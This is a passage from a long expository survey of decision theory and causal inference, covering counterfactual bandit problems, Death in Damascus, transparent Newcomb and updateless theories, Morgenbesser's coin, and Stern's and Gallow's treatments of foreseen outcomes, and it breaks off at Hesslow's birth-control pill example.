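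Conditioning gives a 15% payout rate for both machines and surgery gives 30% for both, so neither helps a gambler choose between them. But she also knows which machine she is inclined to play. If it is M1, then either she is sober and the lights are steady, or she is drunk and the lights are blinking. In those two cases M1 pays out 10% and 20% of the time, an average of 15%, while M2 pays out 50% and 40%, an average of 45%. If she is inclined to play M2, the averages are reversed. She therefore wins 45% of the time if she always goes against her inclination, compared with 15% if she follows it.

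Bareinboim and colleagues propose that the gambler choose the machine x that maximizes E[Yₓ | X = x′], her expected winnings from playing x when she is inclined to play x′. Here X is the machine she would play if left to herself, and Yₓ is what she would win if surgery set her choice to x. As in Pearl's three-step procedure, the evidence, in this case her inclination, updates the background terms before the surgery.

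A causal decision theorist can accept this advice. In *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017) give the inclination its own node, separate from the final choice. The gambler then conditions on her inclination, as she would on any other observation, and performs surgery on her choice. The smoking example in which the gene produces a craving had the same structure, but there the craving made no difference to the choice.

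In a second version of the casino, Bareinboim and colleagues change the payouts so that the method of evaluation determines the verdict:

| Chance of winning | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| By conditioning on the choice | 40% | 15% |
| By surgery | 35% | 37.5% |
| By surgery, for gamblers inclined to M1 | 40% | 60% |
| By surgery, for gamblers inclined to M2 | 30% | 15% |

A gambler who studied other people's winnings would choose M1, and one who studied a randomised trial would choose M2. A gambler who goes against her inclination would win more often than either of them, 45% of the time on average.

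Following one's inclination is sometimes better than going against it. *Structural Causal Bandits*, by Lee and Bareinboim, gives an example in which a hidden factor is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a variable X naturally takes the opposite value, and a reward follows whenever the two differ. The reward is certain if nobody intervenes, but its probability falls to 50% if someone sets X without regard to its natural value. An agent whose inclination worked like X should therefore follow that inclination.

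### Measuring what the other choice would have paid

To estimate E[Yₓ | X = x′], an experimenter stops each gambler as she is about to play, records which machine she was going to use, and then assigns her a machine at random. The experimenter averages the results separately for each recorded inclination. An ordinary randomised trial does not record the inclination, so it recovers only the overall average of 30%.

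With two machines, the gambler can also work out the answer from the two sets of figures she already has. Half of all gamblers are inclined to each machine, so the randomised rate for M1 is an average over both groups:

30% = ½ × 15% + ½ × E[Y₁ | X = 2]

This gives 45% for gamblers who are inclined to M2 but play M1. With more machines, the method leaves too many unknowns. Forney and colleagues describe a casino with four machines, where gamblers win 20% of the time by following their inclination and 40% when assigned at random. The same calculation shows that the other three machines pay out about 47% on average, but not which of them is best. One pays out 60%, another 50% and the third 30%, but which machine pays which rate depends on the gambler's inclination, so she needs the recorded inclinations to find the best one.

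Bareinboim and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of 1,000 plays. A standard learning algorithm that ignored the inclination won about 150 fewer plays than the best possible strategy, as expected from winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. An algorithm that treated the inclination as one more piece of information won about 11 fewer. Their own version, which also learned from records of other gamblers following their inclinations, won about one fewer. Most of the improvement therefore came from recording the inclination.

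The inclination must be the one that the hidden factors produce. If a gambler has already decided to switch machines and reports the machine she now plans to play, she should not switch again.

An experiment can sometimes measure quantities like E[Yₓ | X = x′], the average outcome of action x among people inclined to choose x′, although statisticians used to think this was impossible. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, pointed out that an experimenter cannot both give a person a treatment and withhold it. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, worked out how far this limitation extends, assuming that each person or other unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. Under that assumption, an experimenter can record which machine a gambler is inclined to play and also see what she wins on an assigned machine, because her inclination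 and her winnings come from different mechanisms. But he cannot also see what she would have won by following her inclination, since that would run the payout mechanism twice.

If a patient went untreated and is still ill, a doctor cannot measure how he would have fared with treatment, because that would require seeing his outcome both with and without it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that a causal model can give a definite value to a counterfactual that no available experiment can measure.

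Some combinations of outcomes that sound impossible to observe together can be measured. Suppose a college uses one program to decide admissions and another to award scholarships. An experimenter can send both programs the same application under different names and learn how the admissions program responds to one apparent race and the scholarship program to another. In general, Raghavan and Bareinboim show that even the most flexible experiment can sample a set of outcomes together only if no outcome in the set, and no cause of one, has to occur under two different settings.

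Raghavan and Bareinboim also show that an agent can use more than her inclination. In their example, a woman wants to limit her time on a social media site that exploits her habits, and each evening she chooses between her phone and her computer. She keeps within her limit 65% of the time by following her inclination, 70% by choosing at random, and 75% by taking her inclination into account. If she also logs in briefly on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear, and then decides which device to use, she succeeds 80% of the time. The figures come from an invented model, but Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that, for problems with this structure, no strategy based on measurable quantities does better than the last one.

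Later work builds on this result. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim) places the measurable counterfactuals between the effects of interventions and the remaining counterfactuals. It also defines causal graphs with assumptions that experiments of this kind could test. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) examines which other quantities the new measurements make it possible to calculate or bound.

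### An inclination that undermines itself

The casino's gambler can settle on a choice because her inclination stays informative after she decides to go against it. In *Death in Damascus*, a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a traveller's evidence changes when she changes her mind. She meets Death in Damascus and learns that he will come for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where she will be and will wait for her there.

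Suppose that his forecast is right 99% of the time whichever city she chooses, that survival is worth 100 to her and death 0, and that the journey costs 1. These numbers are invented. If q is the probability she gives to fleeing, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is

0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q

Surgery on the act does not change this probability, p, so staying is worth 100p and fleeing is worth 100(1 − p) − 1.

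| Her probability of fleeing | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 10.8 | 88.2 |
| 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 90% | 89.2% | 89.2 | 9.8 |

An agent who expects to stay should flee, but once she expects to flee, she should stay. If she acts on her initial credences, she can stop after one calculation, but her choice then depends on what she happened to expect at the start. She also ignores new evidence about what she will do, since finding that fleeing looks better makes her more likely to flee.

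Brian Skyrms proposed a way to take this into account in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent raises the probability of whichever option looks better, recalculates the options' values, and repeats. If the traveller starts with a 10% probability of fleeing, she might raise it to 30%, which reduces the advantage of fleeing from 77 to 38. At 45% the advantage is about 9. If her adjustments are small enough, she settles near 49.5%, where the options are equally good and she has no reason to adjust further. Skyrms called this a deliberational equilibrium.

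James Joyce argued in 2012 that an agent should act only on beliefs that include all the relevant evidence freely available to her. Her own deliberation provides such evidence, so she should keep deliberating until she reaches equilibrium, after which she may take either option. Frank Arntzenius had also defended deliberation to equilibrium, in 2008, but he took its outcome to be the agent's final probabilities for her options, which he called a mixed decision. Neither view determines which city the traveller should choose at equilibrium.

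Deliberation can also change the verdict when one option looks clearly better at first. In Egan's case of the button that kills all psychopaths, suppose that pressing is worth +10 to an agent who is not a psychopath and −90 to one who is, and that not pressing is worth 0. The agent is 95% likely to be a psychopath if she presses and 1% likely if she does not. If she begins with a 1% chance of pressing, her credence that she is a psychopath is about 2%. Pressing is then worth about +8, so she should press if she acts on her initial credences. If she deliberates instead, she becomes more inclined to press, which raises her credence that she is a psychopath and lowers the value of pressing. She stops when her chance of pressing is about 10%, where both options are worth 0. This result is closer to the common view that she should not press, but it still permits her to press.

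Conditional on either act, the traveller has a 1% chance of surviving, so staying is worth 1 and fleeing is worth 0. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) also favours staying when Death is never wrong, because the merchant in its version might as well save the cost of the trip. Yudkowsky and Soares think staying is obviously correct. They object that a causal decision theorist who expects to stay treats Death as able to predict everything about her except this final decision.

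Their objection has some merit. If Death remains 99% accurate, travellers who deliberate to equilibrium survive no more often than those who stay, and about half of them also pay for a journey. Their average payoff is about 0.5, compared with 1 for those who stay. The equilibrium value of 49.5 is what a traveller would get on average if she chose by tossing a coin that Death could not foresee. Under any of these theories she should toss such a coin if she had one, but she has no reason in the story to think that Death cannot foresee the result of her deliberation.

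Some philosophers have hoped to reconcile the evidential and causal theories by appealing to deliberation. In the original tickle defence, an agent observes a craving that screens off her act from its hidden cause. In the deliberational version, she observes her own changing probabilities instead. If the predictor's forecast depends only on these, her final act gives her no further evidence about it, and conditioning gives the same result as surgery. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines Simon Huttegger's version of this argument, which uses Skyrms's model. In Newcomb's problem, deliberation always leads to the same conclusion, because taking both boxes beats taking one by $1,000 whatever the agent currently expects. In Damascus, the better option changes with her expectations, and the paper concludes that reconciling the two theories there requires more questionable assumptions.

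### When the agent can see the money

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box on seeing it full, and nothing otherwise. His forecasts are right 99% of the time.

The predictor has to forecast what she would do if she saw a full box. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, the problem makes no sense if he fills the box whenever he expects her to take one box, because an agent who takes one box when it is empty and both when it is full would prove him wrong every time. They avoid this by letting the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule, which assigns an act to each observation she might make.

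Suppose she sees the million. Taking one box gives her $1,000,000 and taking both gives her $1,001,000. She already knows what the box contains, so her act is no longer evidence about it, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. If she sees that the box is empty, both theories still recommend two-boxing, which gives her $1,000.

An agent who could choose her rule before the forecast would compare the averages that each rule produces:

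| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The first figure is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, and the third is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000. (The corresponding footnote in MacDermott and colleagues has $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000, which would give $10,990.) Agents who follow either EDT or CDT therefore get $11,000 on average. Either agent would gladly commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 if the other box turned out to be full.

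### Why both changes are needed

Choosing a rule before the forecast gives a much better average. MacDermott and colleagues show that to get this benefit, the agent must both evaluate rules instead of acts and stop conditioning on what she sees. The table shows what happens when she makes only one of these changes. In each cell, the first figure is for taking one box when it is full and the second is for taking both. The probability she gave to a full box before looking is f.

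| | Keeps the observation | Drops the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the act | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 × f or $1,000,000 × f + $1,000 |
| Sets the rule | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $990,010 or $11,000 |

Taking one box comes out ahead only if she both sets the rule, rather than just the act, and drops the observation that the box is full. If she sets the rule but still assumes the box is full, the rule can't make a full box more likely. If she drops the observation but sets only the act, the probability of a full box stays at f.

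In the casino, by contrast, it makes no difference whether the gambler evaluates acts or rules. Her rule affects her winnings only through the machine she plays, so its value is

E(U | do(rule)) = Σ P(o) E(U | o, do(act = rule(o)))

where o ranges over what she might observe, here her two possible inclinations. P(o) is the same for every rule, so she gets the best rule by choosing the best act for each observation. She can keep her inclination as evidence and lose nothing.

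The equation fails in the transparent Newcomb problem because the chance of seeing a full box is 99% under one rule and 1% under another. An agent who asks only what to do once the box is full overlooks this difference. The problem arises only when someone or something has responded to her rule for using an observation, so she has no reason to ignore ordinary observations, such as a blood test result.

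### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateful if it evaluates acts and keeps observations as evidence, and updateless if it evaluates rules and drops the observations. An agent can combine either approach with conditioning, with surgery on a graph of physical causes, or with surgery on a graph that also represents logical dependence. The six combinations include EDT and CDT in their usual updateful forms, and FDT, which is updateless.

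| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

All three updateless theories recommend taking one box when the box is transparent, so FDT's verdict there does not depend on its unusual treatment of logic. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, however, the players observe nothing before they choose, so dropping observations changes nothing. Updateless CDT still recommends defecting, because an agent's physical rule does not affect her copy's rule. A theory recommends cooperating only if it conditions on the agent's rule or counts the logical dependence between her rule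 and her copy's.

Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in all three problems and avoids the difficulty of supposing that a computation has a different output. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two theories seem to disagree only in problems like the smoking gene, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a version of updateless CDT under the name policy-based causal decision theory. A policy is another name for a decision rule. For each available act a, the agent considers the policy of being someone who takes a in her present problem D, written π(D, a), and chooses the act with the highest value of

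Σ P(o | do(policy = π(D, a))) U(o)

where o now stands for an outcome. Barnett prefers surgery to conditioning because it recommends smoking in the smoking-gene case, while setting the policy still favours one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Paying a known cost

An agent who takes one transparent box leaves behind $1,000 that she can see and could take for free. The main argument for doing so is that she would have committed to it given the chance. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can get the same $990,010 that commitment would bring, without committing, if she reliably acts as she would have committed to act. The philosopher Christopher Meacham, whose view Barnett discusses, considers a decision theory flawed if its followers act differently from how they would have committed to act.

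The cost is harder to accept in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he pays the agent $10,000, provided he forecasts that she would have given him $100 on tails. It lands tails, and he asks for the $100. Assuming that he never errs, the policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average, but an agent who pays after seeing tails gets nothing in return. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she at least leaves with the million. A person who keeps the coin toss as evidence should refuse.

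The calculation also depends on which probability of heads she uses. Paying is the better policy as long as that probability is above about 1%, but after the toss she knows the coin landed tails. A defender of policy selection must therefore explain why she should use her earlier probabilities when she now has better information. The usual answer is that the predictor made his forecast without that information, and that her policy influenced him.

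Barnett considers the objection that agents cannot choose their policies. A policy is just a list of acts, one for each decision problem, so anyone who can choose an act can choose the corresponding entry in the list. This is a good answer, but it leaves open whether an entry chosen today can affect a forecast made yesterday.

Another objection is that the agent has changed the problem. She has to decide what to do when the box is full, but she evaluates policies partly by what they would earn if it were empty. Barnett replies that the theory still recommends an act in the problem she faces and changes only how that act is evaluated. That is correct, but it does not justify the method. The possibility of an empty box still seems irrelevant to someone who can see the million.

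A third objection concerns past mistakes. In an example that Barnett developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. If she registered last year, she gets a $100 discount, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is the probability that she registered, joining is worth

p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

so she should join only if p is at least one half. The best plan was to register and then join, which would have gained her $50. If policy selection told her to carry out her part of the best plan now, she would join even if she had almost certainly forgotten to register.

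Barnett avoids this result by letting the policies differ only in the act the agent is now considering. The theory then treats her having registered as a fact with probability p, and gives the same advice as CDT. Barnett anticipates the objection that this restriction is ad hoc, and replies that an agent who is truly uncertain about a past act cannot also treat it as part of the policy she controls.

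This reply is hard to reconcile with what Barnett says about Derek Parfit's case of an armed robbery. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and may kill the whole family anyway so that nobody can report his car's number plate. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has less reason to fear that he will write down the number. Barnett holds that a policy-based agent would not record the number even if he had somehow survived without taking the drug, because not recording it was part of the best plan. But that plan also included taking the drug, which he did not do. If the gym customer should not complete a plan whose first step she probably missed, then the man, who certainly missed the first step of his, should not complete it either. The robber also cannot predict what the man will do, so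 the man gains nothing by letting him escape.

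## Evidence about what the act will cause

Blood test results and inclinations are evidence from before the act. An agent may also know something about what happens afterwards, and some of that may depend on what she does.

### Morgenbesser's coin

Someone is about to toss a fair coin and offers Lucky a bet on heads. Lucky declines, and the coin lands heads. Nothing he did affected the toss. Most people think he would have won if he had bet. The example, which philosophers credit to Sidney Morgenbesser, is puzzling because the coin landed after Lucky made his choice. If we supposed that he bet and replayed everything after his choice, he would have had only a 50% chance of winning, but people hold the actual result fixed.

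People seem to reason the same way outside the casino. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, describes a passenger who narrowly misses a plane, which then crashes because of chance events unconnected with him. It is natural for him to think that he would have been in the crash if he had caught the plane.

A causal graph can explain this. Let B be 1 if Lucky bets, H be 1 if the coin lands heads and W be 1 if he wins. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz writes the case as the structural equation

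W ← B × H

In fact B is 0 and H is 1. Surgery changes B to 1, but no arrow runs from B to H, so H stays at 1 and W becomes 1. Surgery therefore keeps whatever the act does not influence, even if it happens after the act. If betting had led the dealer to toss a different coin, the result would be downstream of the bet, and Lucky would again have an even chance. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose theory Schwarz is discussing, defends this reading of counterfactuals in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022).

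The result also depends on having the right variables. *Counterfactuals thick and thin*, a LessWrong post, describes someone who guesses heads when the coin lands tails. If we hold the coin fixed, a guess of tails would have been right. But if we add a variable for whether the guess and the coin differ, and hold that fixed instead, we get the silly result that the coin would have landed heads if she had guessed tails. In the causal graph, whether they differ is an effect of the guess, so surgery on the guess does not hold it fixed.

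*Morgenbesser's Coin* (2021) argues that there is good reason to question the common verdict that Lucky would have won. Some philosophers hope to define causation in terms of counterfactuals, but they can't if we need to know what is causally independent of what before we can judge a counterfactual. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2022) also questions the verdict, arguing that we can't infer from a fact's causal independence that it would have stayed the same.

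Whoever is right about Lucky, a decision maker has a practical reason to keep the result. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, describes a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Before the agent decides, an oracle who reliably sees the future tells her that it will land tails. If she evaluates the bet by imagining a fresh toss, its value is

½ × $100 − ½ × $50 = $25

and she should accept a bet that she knows she will lose. Keeping the result gives −$50, so she should refuse.

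### Foreseeing black lungs

The oracle's news is harder to use when it concerns something the agent's act can influence. Stern (2021), in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls a choice exotic if the agent has evidence about its outcome. In one of his cases, an agent would enjoy smoking but would hate to get lung cancer. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. An oracle tells her that her lungs will blacken, and she must decide whether to smoke.

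Suppose, using invented numbers, that smokers' lungs always blacken, as do the lungs of 10% of non-smokers. The chance of cancer is 40% with black lungs and 5% with clear ones. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100. Without the oracle, the expected value of smoking is 10 − 40 = −30 and that of abstaining is −8.5, so she should abstain. If she takes it as given that her lungs will blacken, her risk of cancer is 40% either way. The expected value of smoking is still −30, but that of abstaining falls to −40. Stern thinks it is clear that she should then smoke, because abstaining can no longer protect her lungs.

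To get this verdict, she has to perform the surgery before she conditions on the evidence, as Hitchcock noticed. If she conditions on black lungs first, she learns only that her lungs would blacken if events took their usual course. Surgery on her smoking then recalculates the state of her lungs, and abstaining again looks like a way to save them. If she performs the surgery first, the evidence is about the world in which she has made her choice. Hitchcock favours this order because the agent does make a choice, and the oracle has seen what follows it. In symbols, she uses P(cancer | do(smoke), black lungs).

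Stern then adds a gene that also blackens the lungs but protects its carriers from cancer. Suppose that 20% of people have the gene, that their lungs always blacken, and that the gene lowers the risk of cancer for people with black lungs from 40% to 5%. The gene doesn't affect whether people smoke.

If the agent smokes, her black lungs are not evidence about the gene, so her chance of having it stays at 20% and her risk of cancer is 33%. If she abstains, something else must have blackened them, most likely the gene. Among 1,000 non-smokers, 200 have black lungs because of the gene and 80 for other reasons, so her chance of having the gene is about 71%, and her risk of cancer is 15%. Under Hitchcock's method, smoking is worth −23 and abstaining −15, so she should abstain.

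A causal decision theorist should reject this reason for abstaining. Her choice can't give her the gene, and she has already accepted that her lungs will blacken. Smoking and the gene are correlated only because she has conditioned on black lungs, which are a collider, or common effect, of the two.

Evidence from before an act can create a misleading correlation between the act and an outcome, but surgery removes it. Stern imagines a planet where two genes make people short. One also inclines them to smoke, and the other gives them cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short and would find smoking unpleasant. Abstaining would be evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, which would make the cancer gene a more likely explanation of his height. Conditioning therefore gives him a reason to smoke. Surgery removes this reason by deleting the arrow from the smoking gene to his act. But surgery leaves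 the arrows from an act to its effects in place, so it cannot remove a correlation that comes from conditioning on one of those effects.

Real statistics contain the same pattern. Underweight babies are more likely to survive if their mothers smoked, because other causes of low birth weight are more dangerous. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. If she conditions on this, taking up smoking is evidence that the baby will survive, although it does not remove the more dangerous causes.

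### The fallen door

Stern discusses a simpler example from the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will choose one of the 1,000 houses in a neighbourhood at random, break down its door if it is still standing, and steal what he can. A resident looks into an infallible crystal ball and sees that her own door will be down tomorrow morning. The question is whether she should kick it down herself, which would hurt her foot but would neither attract nor deter the burglar.

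Suppose a burglary would cost her 10,000 and the kick 10, and a storm has a one in 1,000 chance of knocking the door down. If she kicks the door, her kick explains why it is down, and the chance of a burglary is one in 1,000. Her expected loss is 20, made up of 10 for the kick and 10 for the risk of burglary. If she leaves the door alone, either a burglar or a storm must have brought it down. These are about equally likely, so her expected loss is about 5,000. Keeping the fallen door as evidence therefore strongly favours kicking it, and kicking would remain the better choice unless the chance of a storm knocking the door down were about one in two or higher.

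Kicking the door does not influence which house the burglar chooses, so by causal standards it only hurts her foot. Stern notes that some people may still want to kick it so that the vision comes true harmlessly, and he does not try to settle whether they are right. He wants to find a rule that gives the causal verdict.

### Stern's two-step rule

Under this rule, the agent still treats her options as interventions. If she also has evidence about an effect of her act, she should update on an intervention that brings about that effect instead of conditioning on the effect itself.

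Clamping the door deletes the arrows from both the kick and the burglar. The door will be down whatever she or the burglar does, so it is no longer evidence about the burglar. The chance of a burglary is one in 1,000 for both options, so she should leave the door alone, losing 10 instead of 20. In the lung case with the gene, clamping keeps the chance of having the gene at 20%. Smoking is worth −23 and abstaining −33, so she should smoke.

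The method avoids misleading correlations in general because an intervention on the foreseen effect is not an effect of the act, and so cannot be a collider between the act and anything else.

But the oracle said only that the agent's lungs would blacken, not that anyone would intervene on them, and the usual rule for learning from evidence is to condition on exactly what one has learned. Stern again relies on the idea that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, but he adds that a genuine choice must be independent of whatever the agent already has evidence about. He finds a similar idea in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a person's present choice is, for her, irrelevant to any past event, even if other people can treat it as a sign of the past. Ramsey was describing a person who regards only the past as settled. Stern extends the idea to the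 part of the future that someone with a crystal ball also regards as settled.

On this defence, an agent should treat a future effect of her act differently once she has news of it. Without the oracle's news, she should let her choice affect the probability that her lungs will blacken, since that is how smoking harms her. After hearing the news, she has to treat her choice and the blackening as independent. Stern explains that a genuine choice must not be caused by the factors under consideration, and must not be evidentially connected with anything the agent has evidence about. Surgery on the act secures both kinds of independence when her evidence concerns only things the act does not affect. When she foresees an effect of the act, she has to secure the evidential independence separately.

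More recently, Stern has linked the rule to his suggestion that a person is genuinely choosing only if the chances don't favour any option. Suppose the resident has an even chance of kicking the door. Conditioning on the fallen door raises that chance to about 99.8%, because a kick is by far the most likely explanation. Clamping the door leaves the chance at 50%. Someone who accepts this strict view of choice therefore has a reason to clamp.

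### What clamping leaves out

A resident who has seen her door lying on the ground should be more worried about burglars than her neighbours, but the rule gives her the same one in 1,000 chance. Stern does not think she should believe this figure. He accepts that, as far as she knows, her lungs may blacken because she smokes, or her door may be down because of the burglar. He only wants her to set these possibilities aside while she chooses.

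However, the figure can lead her to make bad choices. Suppose she can insure against burglary for 100. If she is away from home and cannot kick the door, the door is not an effect of anything she might do, so Stern's rule lets her keep it as evidence. The chance of a burglary is then about 50%, and she should buy the insurance. Now suppose she is at home and can kick the door as well as buy insurance. The rule clamps the door, which reduces the expected benefit of insurance from about 5,000 to 10, so under the rule she should refuse it. But being able to kick a door she has no intention of kicking should not make insurance a bad purchase.

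Stern acknowledges that clamping an effect can cut it off from background circumstances that matter to the decision, and he leaves open how to revise the rule.

An agent can avoid this result by using the older formula of Lewis and Skyrms. She lets the fallen door inform her credence p that the burglar will come, then keeps p the same for both options, because neither influences him:

| Treatment of the fallen door | Kick | Leave the door alone |
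|---|---|---|
| Keep as evidence after the surgery | −20 | about −5,000 |
| Clamp | −20 | −10 |
| Use it to set p before comparing the acts | −10,000p − 10 | −10,000p |

Leaving the door alone is better by 10 whatever p is. If she doesn't expect to kick the door, p is about one half, and she should also buy the insurance. The agent first conditions on all her evidence, including what she foresees, and then asks what each act would bring about. Gallow defends this order as the orthodox one for CDT.

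Gallow also objects to clamping when the act does influence what the agent foresees. Suppose that only smoking blackens the lungs, a detail not in Stern's original case. Clamping still favours smoking, which it values at −30, over abstaining, which it values at −40. But if the agent abstains, her lungs will stay clear and her risk of cancer will be only 5%, so abstaining is really worth −5. The oracle told her that her lungs would blacken, not that they would blacken whatever she did. If she finds herself abstaining, she should conclude that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered the prophecy.

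He makes the point more starkly with a choice between $1 and $100. An oracle tells the agent that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she clamps this fact, she will be $100 richer even if she takes the $1, so the rule permits taking the $1. But the prophecy is presumably true because she will take the $100, and clamping removes that connection. This seems a decisive objection to applying the rule without first asking how the foreseen event could come about.

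The orthodox method also has difficulties. In one of Gallow's examples, a pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it, but the armour would cost his life savings. He values his life at 10 and his savings at 1. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If we clamp his survival, buying the armour is worth 10 and going without is worth 11, so the armour is a waste of money. Conditioning on his survival after the surgery gives the same result. In Gallow's version of CDT, the answer depends on what the pauper expects to do. If c is his probability of buying the armour, buying it is worth 9 + c and going without is worth 11 − 9c, so he should buy it if c is above 20% and keep his savings if c is below 20%.

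Gallow explains the first verdict by imagining that the pauper buys the armour and survives. The armour probably saved him, so it was worth the money, even though he knew beforehand that he would live. Gallow considers it a defect that the advice depends on the pauper's expectations, but points out that CDT already has this problem in ordinary cases of prediction, such as *Death in Damascus*.

### The library of Alexandria

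An agent may know that an outcome won't happen but not know what will happen instead. In a 2007 example by Andy Egan, an agent has a time machine that can travel to Alexandria just before its library burns down. She can send a fleet of fire engines to save the whole library, or go herself and steal a single precious volume. She knows from history that the library burned, but one volume could have survived unnoticed. Egan argued that she should steal the volume.

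Suppose the fire engines would ordinarily have a 50% chance of saving everything, and otherwise save nothing. The agent has a 90% chance of getting the volume out. The library is worth 1,000 and the volume 1. If she ignores history, sending the engines is worth 500 and stealing the volume 0.9. If she performs the surgery and then conditions on the fact that the library was not saved, sending the engines is worth nothing and stealing the volume is still worth 0.9. Egan used the case against CDT because the theory seems to recommend sending the engines when the agent relies on their ordinary chances of success.

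Clamping does not apply straightforwardly here, because surgery sets a variable to a single value, while history leaves two possibilities, that no volume survived or that one did. Stern suggests a weaker manipulation that rules out a complete rescue but lets the act influence which of the remaining outcomes occurs. Many probability distributions meet this condition, and he and the philosopher Stephan Hartmann have been working on a way to choose among them. Their method would select the distribution closest to the agent's earlier one while leaving the probabilities of the outcome's other causes unchanged.

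### Price's opposing conclusion

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, agrees that evidence from a crystal ball can properly guide a choice. But while Stern keeps an objective notion of causation and restricts what the agent may treat as evidence while choosing, Price thinks we should understand causation partly through the evidence that an act provides to the person choosing it.

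Price begins with a tension in David Lewis's work. Lewis held that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have a degree of belief in it equal to that chance. He made an exception for people with direct information about the result, for example from a crystal ball, who should follow that information instead. Price argues that, in certain decisions, this exception amounts to recommending EDT, although Lewis firmly defended CDT.

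One way to remove the exception is to say that a reliable crystal ball changes the chances themselves, an idea Price takes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Price proposes the same for causation. If an act really is evidence for an earlier event from the chooser's own point of view, he argues, then causation in that case is strange but still matches the evidence, so CDT and EDT give the same advice. He recommends taking one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, but thinks evidentialists should agree with causalists in more realistic cases.

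Gallow's example of two Christmas presents shows a drawback of this view. A girl and her brother will each receive one of the presents, one of which contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. She can put a decorative sticker on either present. An oracle tells her that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. If she wants the toy and conditions on this after the surgery, she should put the sticker on her own present. According to Gallow, Price would say that by doing so she causes Santa to have put the toy there.

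Gallow thinks the sticker does not help her. Someone who could see inside the presents would know that moving the sticker would not change what is in them. If she values the toy at $100 and pays $90 for the right to put the sticker on her own present, this observer would see that she wasted her money, whichever present holds the toy. Price can reply that the observer has evidence she lacks, and that causation depends on her perspective as the one choosing. But if two people can disagree about whether a sticker influenced Santa and both be right, causation is much less objective than most causal decision theorists believe.

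### Present evidence in a coarse model

Stern points out that an ordinary medical test can raise the same problem as a crystal ball. Suppose a patient reads a study whose model contains only smoking, the gene, later blackening of the lungs, and cancer. A scan shows that her lungs are already black. The model has no variable for the present state of her lungs, but she knows that black lungs stay black, so she enters the result as later blackening.

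If she conditions on her black lungs after setting her smoking, the model treats her choice as a possible explanation for them. Smoking tomorrow can't explain today's scan, so this gives her the same mistaken reason to abstain as the oracle did. Clamping the later state of her lungs removes the mistake and favours smoking by ten points, assuming that further smoking would do them no more damage. If it could, she should not clamp their later state.

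A better remedy is to add a variable for the present state of her lungs, with an arrow to their later state. The scan is then evidence from before the act, so she can condition on it in the usual way. Suppose she has never smoked, and the scan is as strong a sign of the gene as black lungs were for non-smokers before. Her chance of having the gene is then about 71%, and her risk of cancer is 15% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth −5 and abstaining −15.

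Clamping gives the same ten-point difference but puts her risk at 33%, because it discards the scan's evidence about the gene. If she also had to decide on a costly treatment worthwhile only for patients with a risk above 20%, she would accept it based on clamping but decline it based on the more detailed model.

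## Intermediate effects and one's own later choices

Agents rarely know in advance what an act will lead to, so they have to work out how it will affect the mediators, the variables that lie between the act and the outcome. Ordinary surgery on the act lets each mediator change in response. But people often want to compare two options with other things equal, and if they hold a mediator fixed to do this, they can reverse which option looks better.

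### The pill and thrombosis

The standard example comes from Germund Hesslow, and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) retells it. Doctors suspect that a birth-control pill causes thrombosis (blood clots). But pregnancy also causes thrombosis, so the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy.

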